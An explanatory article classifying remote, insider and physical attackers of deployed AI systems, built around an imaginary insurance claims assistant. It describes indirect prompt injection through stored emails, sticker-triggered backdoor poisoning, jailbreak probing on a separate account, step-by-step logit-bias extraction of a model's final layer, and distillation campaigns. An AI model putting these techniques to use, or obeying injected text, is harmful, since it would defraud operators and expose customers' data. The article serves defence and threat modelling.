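# Insider, physical and remote attacks on deployed AI systems

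## What is the attack surface of a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with the serving software, instructions, data sources, tools, hardware and staff that keep it running. People attack these systems to make money, obtain private records, copy the model or stop the service. Security analysts often begin by asking what access an attack requires. Remote attackers work through a public interface or through data the system takes in. Insiders already have an employee's or a contractor's permissions. Physical attackers can touch the machines or the objects in front of the system's cameras. These distinctions help in choosing defenses, because a filter on incoming email can't stop an administrator who is able to turn it off.

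The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as all the points on its boundary where an attacker could try to get in, have some effect or take data out. This broad definition suits AI because many attacks on a model involve no break-in. The attacker sends a message by the normal route, and the message has an effect. An attack vector is one particular method of getting in or getting something out, such as using an administrator's stolen password or a doctored photograph.

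A threat model sets out which attackers a defender expects, what they can reach and what defences they face. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, ties it to the design and development phases. That is rather narrow for a system already in use, because operators can change the attack surface long after those phases end, for example by connecting a new tool.

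### A claims assistant

An imaginary insurer serves as a running example. It has built a claims assistant on a rented model, meaning that the model stays on its developer's servers and the insurer pays to send it requests over the network. The assistant reads customers' emails and photographs, searches an internal database of policies and past claims, and can approve payments of up to €300 on its own.

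Real insurers run similar systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the American insurer Travelers connected OpenAI's models to its claims infrastructure and internal tools for a voice assistant that takes first reports of damage to cars. OpenAI, a vendor describing its own customer, reports that 85–90% of the people who use the assistant complete their filing through it. In Germany, Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Software extracts the text of uploaded invoices, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against policy data, and uncertain cases go to staff.

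Insurers differ on who approves payments. Allianz also uses a group of AI agents in Australia for small food-spoilage claims. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the agents calculate the payout and a human then decides whether to pay it. The imaginary assistant pays small sums without human approval.

### The parts, in the order a request meets them

Requests arrive through the **input channel**, here a mailbox and a photo upload form that anybody can use. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "query access" for the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The degree of access varies by interface. Some interfaces let the sender adjust how the model generates text, and also return the probabilities of candidate words. The insurer's customers have much less access,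 because they can only send an email and receive one in reply.

Software places the **system prompt**, a standing set of instructions that guides the model's tone, rules and task, before the customer's email. The insurer's prompt might state the payment ceiling and list the claims that must go to a person. The prompt is in plain language, and the model processes it in the same stream of text as the email, so a sender may try to override the prompt or get the model to repeat it. Anyone with permission to edit the prompt can change the assistant's behavior with one sentence and no programming.

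The software then adds **retrieved documents** relevant to the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For a damaged car, these might be the policy, a list of repair prices and the earlier correspondence. An attacker who can alter any of these sources can reach the model without being its user. Correspondence is especially risky because strangers wrote it. An email that had no effect in March can stay in the database and return to the model's input in June, when somebody reopens the claim.

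All this text and the photograph go to the model. Its **weights** are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. RAND, the American policy research institute, says they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and calls them the crown jewels of a developer's work. In the example, the weights stay on the developer's servers. If the insurer had instead downloaded a model with openly published weights and trained it further on its own claims, it would hold the resulting weights and have to guard them.

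**Serving software** loads the weights, assembles the input, queues requests and returns the output. The example has two layers of it, one at the developer and one at the insurer. It has the usual weaknesses of software, including dependence on third-party code. It also handles the model's output, and Vassilev and colleagues warn about this step. If the software pastes the output into a web page, or builds a command from it that runs without supervision, anyone who can influence the output can also influence the page or command.

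**Tools** let the model's output affect other systems. The claims assistant has a database search and a payment function, which make it an agent, a model that acts through tools. An agent works in a loop. Its output calls a tool, the tool's result goes back into the input, and the model continues from there, so one bad document can influence several later steps. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the impact of a successful manipulation with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the insurer, that means every record the search can return, plus as many payments of up to €300 as the system will issue before somebody notices, since the ceiling applies to each payment and not to the total.

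The system also writes **logs**. David C advises operators to record enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can give early warning. But a log that complete is a second copy of the customers' letters and records that the operator must protect, and another company may hold it. Suncorp, an Australian insurer, plans to send its claims agents' traces to the data platform Databricks in real time, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*.

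The **hardware** underneath includes processors, memory, disks and network equipment, in the developer's data centre and on the insurer's premises. These machines can leak information. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of a device running them, in work that Vassilev and colleagues cite. The phone a customer points at a car is also part of the hardware. MITRE's *AI Model Access*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, includes access to the physical environment where the data is collected, and on that view the car's dented door is part of the insurer's attack surface.

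People administer every one of these parts. ETSI's standard distinguishes developers, system operators and data custodians, but one firm can hold more than one role. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that adapts an open-source model for fraud detection, which makes it both developer and operator. With a rented model, two companies divide the work. The model developer's engineers look after the weights and the machines that run them. The insurer's staff write the system prompt, maintain the database, set the tools' permissions and read the logs. Neither company can inspect everything the claims assistant depends on.

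### Three people and what they can reach

An access position is where an attacker stands relative to the system. A remote attacker has been granted no trust and acts over a network or through data the system takes in. Marta, for example, has never worked for the insurer and has no account on its machines, but she can email the claims mailbox and attach a photograph. She can directly reach only the input channel, but through it she can indirectly cause any action the model will take in response to an email, including a search or a payment. Her email may also stay on file for the model to read again.

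An insider is someone whose authorised access can do harm, whether or not the person knows it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, such as contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. Daniel, an engineer on the insurer's claims platform, is an insider under either definition. He can rewrite the system prompt, raise the payment ceiling, query the customer database without going through the model, and read or delete logs. He could also do damage by accident, for example by opening a malicious attachment. He cannot copy the weights, because his employer has never had them. An engineer at the model developer might be able to copy them but have no access to the insurer's database, so it helps to specify which organisation someone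 is an insider to.

A physical attacker can touch the hardware or alter what the system's sensors observe. Oskar works in a body shop that shares a building with one of the insurer's branch offices. He handles damaged cars before their owners photograph them, so he can change what appears in the photos the assistant receives without sending it anything himself. He can also use a back corridor to reach the cupboard where the branch keeps a server with a copy of the claims database. He has no password or badge. If the insurer gave him a badge to service that server, CISA would count him as an insider as well.

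### Position, knowledge and resources

An attacker's position, knowledge and power are separate but easily confused. Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge as its own dimension. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker has inputs and outputs and little or no other information. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. Researchers study white-box attacks largely to test systems against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

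Insiders can lack white-box knowledge of a model, and remote attackers can come close to having it. Despite all his permissions, Daniel knows the claims assistant's rented model only through its inputs and outputs. If the insurer had instead built on a model with openly published weights, and Marta had found out which one, she could download and study it. She would then have close to white-box knowledge without any inside access. An attacker can also gain knowledge without changing position, by reconstructing a model from its answers, and can then go on to attacks that normally require knowledge of the internals.

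Resources (money, staff, time, equipment) are separate from both. RAND's study of weight theft, which the security company Irregular co-wrote, treats them separately from the methods of attack. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that the study identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and then estimates how feasible each one is for different categories of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A state intelligence service may begin with no more access to the insurer than Marta has, while Daniel, with only a salary and perhaps a grudge, starts with much more. The service could spend its money on gaining better access, for instance by recruiting Daniel, which is one reason people confuse resources with access.

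### What differs from ordinary software

Much of the claims assistant would look familiar to anyone who has secured a web application. The most important difference is that text the model reads can act as an instruction. An ordinary database stores Marta's letter without acting on its contents, but a language model receives the letter through the same channel as the system prompt and the retrieved documents, so it may follow a sentence in the letter that is worded as an instruction. Security researchers call exploiting this weakness prompt injection.

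Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C considers the comparison dangerous, and has the stronger argument when it comes to repairs. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, which helps, but the underlying technology still does not separate instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should use conventional code to limit what the system can do.

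The weights are also unusual in how much of the value sits in one file, or one set of files for a large model, although companies have always had files worth stealing, such as source code. A thief with suitable hardware can run a copy without the training data or the laboratory that produced the model. The owner still has the original, may not notice the theft, and cannot recall the copy. The thief can also train the model further to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

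The defences are also less well established. Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. The evidence for most protections is therefore that they have worked in tests, and a new technique may defeat them. To detect attacks, defenders of ordinary networks exchange known signs of intrusion. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI systems need new kinds of sign, because the existing practice was not designed for their particular risks.

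Deployed AI systems are also exposed to conventional attacks. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning from those that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform where a model runs. Marta attacks the model's statistical behaviour if she adjusts a photograph so that it overestimates the damage to her car. If she instead exploits an unpatched library on the insurer's server to issue the payment herself, she attacks the platform, and the insurer loses the same €300. The taxonomy reasonably covers only the first kind and leaves the second to older classifications, but the insurer has to deal with both. An attacker can also combine them, for example by stealing a model's weights from a badly secured server and using them to work out which photographs will cause it to make errors.

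## How do analysts classify attackers by the access they need?

The simplest classification divides attackers into insiders and outsiders. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes insider threats as originating within the system, usually with a trusted person such as an employee, and outsider threats as coming from a remote or external system. Marta and Daniel fit easily. Oskar doesn't, because nobody at the insurer trusts him, yet he can stand in front of its server.

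More detailed schemes variously classify attackers by what they control, their route to the model, their position or privileges, or the resources behind the attack. A label taken from one scheme can therefore be misleading in another, especially "insider" or "physical".

### What the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues give separate lists of the capabilities needed to attack predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to its inputs, and generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

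The predictive list has six entries. An attacker with training data control can insert or change some of the examples a model learns from. One with model control can change the model's parameters, for example to plant a hidden trigger. Testing data control is the ability to alter inputs to the finished model, such as photographs. Source code control covers the learning algorithm and the third-party libraries it uses, and query access has the meaning given earlier. The last entry, label limit, is a restriction under which an attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

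Some attacks need several of these capabilities. Suppose the insurer trained its own model to estimate repair costs from customers' photographs. Marta could photograph several badly damaged cars with the same sticker on them, so that the model learned to associate the sticker with expensive repairs. Later she could put the sticker on a scratched car and photograph it to get a high estimate. She would need training data control for the first step and testing data control for the second, and the upload form would give her both. Vassilev and colleagues call this a backdoor attack, and report that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need both capabilities. Marta would also be working under a label limit, because the insurer's staff would record the actual cost of each repair.

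The generative list is shorter. It keeps training data control, query access and model control, and adds resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while running. An attacker with resource control can attempt indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. Marta already has some resource control, because the insurer files her emails where the assistant can retrieve them.

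Vassilev and colleagues' category of model control includes attackers who use a public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model further, or who download openly released weights. A stranger can therefore have a capability that one might expect only of the developer's staff, although the stranger's changes affect a separate copy, not the insurer's assistant. A capability on this list is weak evidence of who the attacker is. Training data control, for example, could belong to Marta through the upload form or to Daniel through the database.

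### The route to the model

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains the *AI Model Access* entry, divides attacks into sixteen tactics, or immediate aims, in its July 2026 release. Gaining access to a model is one tactic, and it has four techniques:

- *AI model inference API access* is legitimate access to the interface through which programs send a model inputs and receive its outputs.
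- *AI-enabled product or service* is indirect access, through a product that uses a model internally. The product's logs or metadata may reveal details of the model.
- *Physical environment access* is access to wherever the system collects its data from the real world.
- *Full AI model access* is complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters and its class ontology, the set of categories it can assign.

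Marta has the second kind of access. She could get the first by opening her own account with the developer whose model the insurer rents. MITRE warns that applications built on the same model share its vulnerabilities, so she could look for a jailbreak (an input that gets round a model's restrictions) on her own account and then try it on the insurer's application, where the insurer would see only the final attempt. MITRE notes that an attacker may use different levels of access during one attack.

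MITRE defines the fourth kind by what the attacker knows, but the others by the channel the attacker uses. Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge and access separately, which seems clearer. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate, because someone who has the parameters can also run the model offline and practice an attack there, where the owner is unlikely to notice.

None of the four model-access entries describes Daniel. He can rewrite the system prompt and delete logs without querying the model or learning anything about its internals. ATLAS has other tactics for stealing credentials and gaining higher permissions, but he already has the credentials and permissions he needs. A list of the insurer's attackers based only on the model-access entries would leave him out.

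### Positions and ranks

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) has the scheme closest to a division into remote, inside and physical attackers. It models attackers by their "structural positions within the system boundary" rather than their identities. A supply chain adversary can influence upstream software, build inputs or the distribution of models. An API-level attacker can send requests through normal channels, but can't change code or configuration without a further break-in. An insider with authorised data access can read, inject or manipulate training or operational data within the permitted pipeline. A deployment may face any combination of the three.

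Huang and colleagues classify attackers by position because they want two auditors to be able to repeat an assessment and get the same result. They assume that an attacker who has reached a position can try a technique any number of times, and then ask whether the existing controls would let it work. Assessors score each control from 0 to 3 using evidence such as configuration files and vulnerability scans. The method doesn't estimate how often attacks happen, which is sensible because an operator can inspect its own controls but has to guess at an attacker's intentions.

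The list has no physical position, perhaps because the method draws its evidence from a code repository, which contains little about who can enter a server room. The definition of an insider is also narrow. Daniel's access to customer data fits it, but his power to raise the payment ceiling fits only if settings count as operational data.

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) ranks attackers by privilege. It studies compound AI systems, which combine several models with tools and databases; the claims assistant resembles a small one. The remote attacker can send queries and add files to the retrieval database, but can't see the components or how they connect. The privileged attacker controls some of the components. Depending on the variant, this attacker has white-box access to a model or control of its training data, administers the database, controls the software that schedules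 the work, or can redirect the model's tool calls to malicious tools. The hardware attacker, which Banerjee and colleagues call the most lethal, exploits processors, memory, connections or storage, for instance by inferring secrets from timing, and can sometimes attach equipment to the machine.

These ranks can also be stages of one attack. A remote attacker may use a crafted query to gain higher permissions and become a privileged attacker. A privileged attacker may then reach the processor's performance counters or precise timers, which make hardware attacks possible. A label such as "remote" therefore describes the access an attacker starts with, and a defender who relies on the label alone will underestimate what the attacker can do later.

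The attacker in the paper's own case study doesn't fit this ranking, because they can attack the hardware remotely without privileged access. They rent space on the cloud machines that run the target system and corrupt its memory with Rowhammer, a technique that flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. They need neither administrative rights nor physical access. The hardware class therefore includes both remote cloud customers and people who physically probe the machine. Stronger isolation between customers might stop the remote attack, but it wouldn't prevent physical probing.

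### People, time and money

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the theft of a leading model's weights. It groups 38 attack vectors into nine categories: running unauthorised code (4 vectors), compromising existing credentials (4), undermining the access control system (4), bypassing the primary security system (3), AI-specific attacks (5), nontrivial access to data or networks (3), unauthorised physical access (7), supply chain attacks (3) and human intelligence (5). Human intelligence means spying through people, for example by bribery or extortion.

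For attackers, RAND defines five operational capacities. Each covers operations up to roughly the size shown below.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
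| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, insider | An insider with far less money and expertise | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

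*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on the theft of techniques and know-how, uses the same definitions. According to the study, the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

RAND acknowledges that its single scale combines differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access. Each grade includes the capacities of every grade below it. RAND ranks attackers this way because developers and policymakers want to demand stronger security as models become more capable, and they need an ordered list of attackers on which to base those demands. RAND matches each grade with a level of defence.

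Insiders fit this scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than ten professional hackers with $1 million, but far more access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's explanation for giving both the same grade, which is that a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. The shared grade helps a developer set a security budget but is less useful for deciding how to spend it. A developer could spend a full OC3 budget on patching and network monitoring and still leave its own engineers free to copy the weights.

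The grouping also affects RAND's expert ratings of which attacks are feasible, because the rating for each capacity describes whichever actor in the group is most able to carry out the attack. An OC3 score may therefore refer to a crime syndicate for one vector and an employee for another, and the score doesn't show which.

### Four attacks on the claims assistant

Placing the same four attacks in every scheme makes the differences easier to see. Marta sends an email containing an instruction, which the assistant retrieves months later while handling another customer's claim. Daniel adds a sentence to the system prompt so that the assistant approves his friends' claims. Oskar sticks a pattern on a car door that raises the model's estimate of the repair cost, and in a separate attack he takes the disk holding the claims database from the branch server. The placements apply each scheme's definitions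 to an imaginary company, and a few are arguable.

| Scheme | Marta's stored email | Daniel's edit to the prompt | Oskar's pattern on the door | Oskar's theft of the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST capability | Resource control | Resource control, at a stretch | Testing data control | Outside the taxonomy |
| ATLAS model access | AI-enabled product or service | None of the four | Physical environment | None of the four |
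| RAND category | Left out | Left out | Left out | Unauthorised physical access, going by method alone |
| RAND capacity | OC1 | OC3 | OC1 | OC1 |
| Cascade rank | Remote by access, privileged by technique | Privileged | None | Hardware |
| Access position | API-level attacker | Insider, if the prompt counts as data | None | None |

No attack has a clear place in every row. RAND's categories have the most gaps because RAND deliberately left out training data poisoning, as well as prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution, since neither is likely to form part of a weight theft. That is reasonable in a study of theft, but an insurer that rents its model has no weights to lose. If it used RAND's list as a general inventory of attacks, it would miss the one Marta can launch now.

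Oskar's two attacks are both physical, but they need separate entries in a threat model. The schemes also define "physical" differently. MITRE's physical environment is the scene in front of the camera, so it includes the car door and excludes the disk. RAND's physical category covers getting to equipment, and the hardware rank in *Cascade* covers exploiting it, so both exclude the door. An operator working from one of these schemes might lock the server cupboard and never think about doctored photographs, or the reverse.

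There is also a real conflict over how to classify Marta's email. Banerjee and colleagues assign indirect prompt injection to a privileged attacker with administrative access to the retrieval database. Their remote attacker can add files to that database, but they assume those files can't affect other users. That assumption fails for the claims assistant if one customer's email can turn up in another customer's claim. Banerjee and colleagues note elsewhere that an attacker can plant false content by poisoning a public source such as Wikipedia, which takes no privileges. Vassilev and colleagues' category of resource control fits Marta better, because it requires only the ability to modify something the model will read.

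*Cascade* ranks hardware attackers highest because of what they can reach, which puts the theft of the disk near the top of its scale. RAND's scale puts Oskar at the bottom, as an OC1 attacker, because he needs only an afternoon and perhaps a screwdriver. Both placements are reasonable, but a reader could wrongly take OC1 to mean that Oskar is harmless. A good lock would stop him at little cost, but without one he could do serious damage.

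### Does it matter that RAND's categories overlap?

Even for weight theft, RAND's nine categories don't follow one principle, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge when they reuse them for 44 attack vectors. Some categories are defined by target, such as undermining the access control system, some by method, such as human intelligence, and some by the access required, such as nontrivial access to data or networks. Each category uses whichever dimension is "most operationally useful".

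Each attack vector is a single technique, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns usually chain several together, so operations that cross categories are to be expected under any scheme. For example, bribing a technician to plug a malicious device into a server falls into at least two categories, human intelligence and physical access. Such overlap is a weak objection to classifying attackers by the access they need.

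Classification is harder when a technique could plausibly fit two categories. RAND's 2024 list puts deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain under AI-specific attacks, although it also has a separate category for supply chain attacks. That category includes vendors with access to information, who are insiders under CISA's definition. The 2026 list puts shoulder surfing (reading a screen over someone's shoulder) under physical access and internal surveillance under access to data or networks, although the two are hard to distinguish.

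Such overlaps make vector counts an unreliable way to compare the categories. Between the two studies, the four categories of conventional digital attack shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while physical access and nontrivial access to data or networks together grow from 10 to 18. Part of the change is real, because an overheard sentence can reveal a training technique but not terabytes of weights. Part of it probably reflects how finely the researchers divided each category. The figures don't show that physical attacks have nearly doubled. They also don't measure how much of the danger comes from insiders, since RAND says that insider threats span many categories besides human intelligence.

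RAND's list is for defenders, who don't need its categories to be pure. A vector entered the 2026 list only if it required different security measures from the other vectors and security professionals could clearly tell it apart. A security team can therefore use the list as a checklist, asking what would stop each item. Sorting strictly by access might make the team's job harder. Bribery, extortion and planting a spy as a job candidate begin outside the organisation and end inside it, and a team would want to deal with them together by vetting and monitoring staff. The other schemes aren't pure either. Vassilev and colleagues include a restriction among their capabilities, and MITRE includes a state of knowledge among its kinds of access.

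RAND's categories of attack vectors don't record whether an insider, an outsider or an intruder is acting, so they don't show which of the three deserves more attention. An operator can easily fix this by keeping RAND's vectors and noting beside each one the access the attacker has. Password guessing would normally be remote, organisationally approved access would be inside, and an armed break-in would be physical. A few vectors would need two entries, such as bribery, in which someone with no access pays someone who has plenty.

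## What can an attacker do with nothing but the public interface?

Query access is the easiest kind of access to get. Marta could send queries through the claims mailbox or, better, through her own account with the model's developer. She could try to get answers that the model normally refuses to give, recover text from its training data, run up somebody's bill, or copy the model itself.

### Refused answers, training data and bills

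Developers train models to decline some requests, and many add filters that check the traffic. An attacker can reword a refused request as often as the provider allows, and may need to succeed only once. The American developer Anthropic screens exchanges with its Claude models in two stages. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe that takes little compute examines the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. Anthropic reports that this system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested, and that no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many forbidden requests) has yet been found.

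Repeated attempts still sometimes succeed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an unnamed laboratory that sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

Models can also reproduce passages from their training data, especially passages that appeared many times. An attacker might supply the opening of a suspected passage and see whether the model continues it word for word. Private text can end up in training data without its writers knowing. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to generate training data, and that the conversations contained names, contact details and company data from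 hundreds of people. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has recovered those details from a Xiaomi model. The claims assistant's rented model was never trained on the insurer's files, so Marta can't extract them this way, though she might reach them through the database search.

Running up costs takes less skill. Providers usually charge by the token, and each token of an answer takes processor time, so an attacker can waste the operator's money at little expense by sending short requests that produce long answers. Marta could also send hundreds of emails with long attachments, each setting off several searches. The insurer would pay for all of them, and honest customers might have to wait. An attacker with a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer's programs, can charge queries to that customer. Anthropic found in 2026 that companies reselling access to Claude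 often used keys stolen from legitimate businesses and individuals.

### Recovering a layer from the scores

Model extraction means using a model's outputs to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer's parameters from OpenAI models through the company's ordinary API.

To choose its next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden state **h**. The final layer multiplies this by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns. The result is a list of scores, one per token:

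**z = Wh**

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than *d*. LLaMA 7B, an openly released model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a *d* of 4,096.

An attacker who can see all the scores can send *n* different prompts and place the resulting score vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix **Q**. Each column is **W** times a hidden state, so **Q = WH**, where the columns of **H** are the *n* hidden states. A product of two matrices can't have a higher rank (the number of linearly independent columns) than either of them. Since **W** has only *d* columns, the rank of **Q** is at most *d*, however many prompts the attacker sends. With *d* or more varied prompts, the rank will almost always be exactly *d*. It could be lower only if the hidden states, or the columns of **W**, happened to lie in a space of fewer than *d* dimensions.

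Here is a toy model with five words and *d* = 2.

| Word | True row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| decline | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| dent | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| scratch | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| refer | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The hidden states for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker can see only the three columns of scores, not the hidden states or **W**. Each column has five numbers, but the third column is exactly the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two columns, so the attacker can conclude that *d* = 2.

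For a real model the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as **Q = UΣVᵀ**. The diagonal matrix **Σ** holds the singular values, which measure the size of each independent component of **Q**. In the toy case they are about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Rounding errors in a real model turn the zeros into very small numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next and count the values before that drop.

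The scores also reveal **W**, but only up to an invertible linear transformation. The first two columns of scores equal **WG**, where **G** is the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The attacker therefore gets (1, 3) as the row for "approve" instead of (1, 0), and (2, 1) as the row for "decline" instead of (0, 1). Multiplying by **G** preserves sums, so the row for "scratch" is still the sum of the rows for "approve" and "dent". It can change angles, and here the true rows for "approve" and "decline" are perpendicular but the attacker's are not. In general, the first *d* columns of **UΣ** equal **WG** for some invertible *d*-by-*d* matrix **G**.

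More queries won't reveal **G**. Replacing **W** with **WG** and every **h** with **G⁻¹h** leaves the scores unchanged, because **WGG⁻¹h = Wh**. Carlini and colleagues show that, in theory, the structure of the rest of the model narrows **G** down to a rotation or reflection, but they have no efficient method for doing this.

They knew of no commercial provider that returned all the scores. But OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a number of their choice, called the logit bias, to the scores of particular tokens. Together, these features let an attacker work out the gap between each token's score and that of *R*, the model's most likely token. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside *R*. A token's log probability is its score minus a term that is the same for every token,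 so subtracting *R*'s log probability from that of token *i* cancels the term and leaves *zᵢ + B − z_R*, where *z* is a token's score before any bias. The attacker knows *B*, so they can subtract it to get the gap. They repeat this, four tokens at a time, through the vocabulary.

### What the attack cost, and what providers changed

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models whose dimensions are public. The result was off by at most one for five of them. It was 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, and they found on inspection that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

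With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models. Extracting the whole final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two models that OpenAI has since deprecated. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, finding *d* cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so for security reasons. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct.

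The attack yields only one layer, whereas an employee who copies the weight files gets all of them. In LLaMA 7B, that layer, **W**, contains 32,000 × 4,096 (about 131 million) numbers, a little under 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers, because those aren't linear, and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers describe the changes only as similar to the defences they had proposed, which include removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. Hiding the log probabilities isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out its score from the bias required. The best version took 3.7 queries per score, compared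 with 0.25 when log probabilities were available. All the published variants need logit bias, so removing it would stop them, but customers could no longer use it to control a model's output.

The claims assistant's emails show no scores, so Marta would have to mount this attack from her own account, through an API with the right features.

### Copying behaviour instead of parameters

Ordinary text answers are enough to copy much of what a model can do. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and stores the answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, it minimises

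**−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)**

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns. The teacher's own scores don't appear in this formula, so withholding them doesn't prevent distillation.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. These companies especially want the teacher's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because a student can learn the intermediate steps from it. They can also use the teacher to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own attempts.

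### The campaigns of 2026

In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

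OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee the same month. It said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

Anthropic's figures for later in the year are much larger.

| Company | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
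| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at detection, so the table doesn't give a growth rate. But Alibaba's total alone is about nine times the entire February total.

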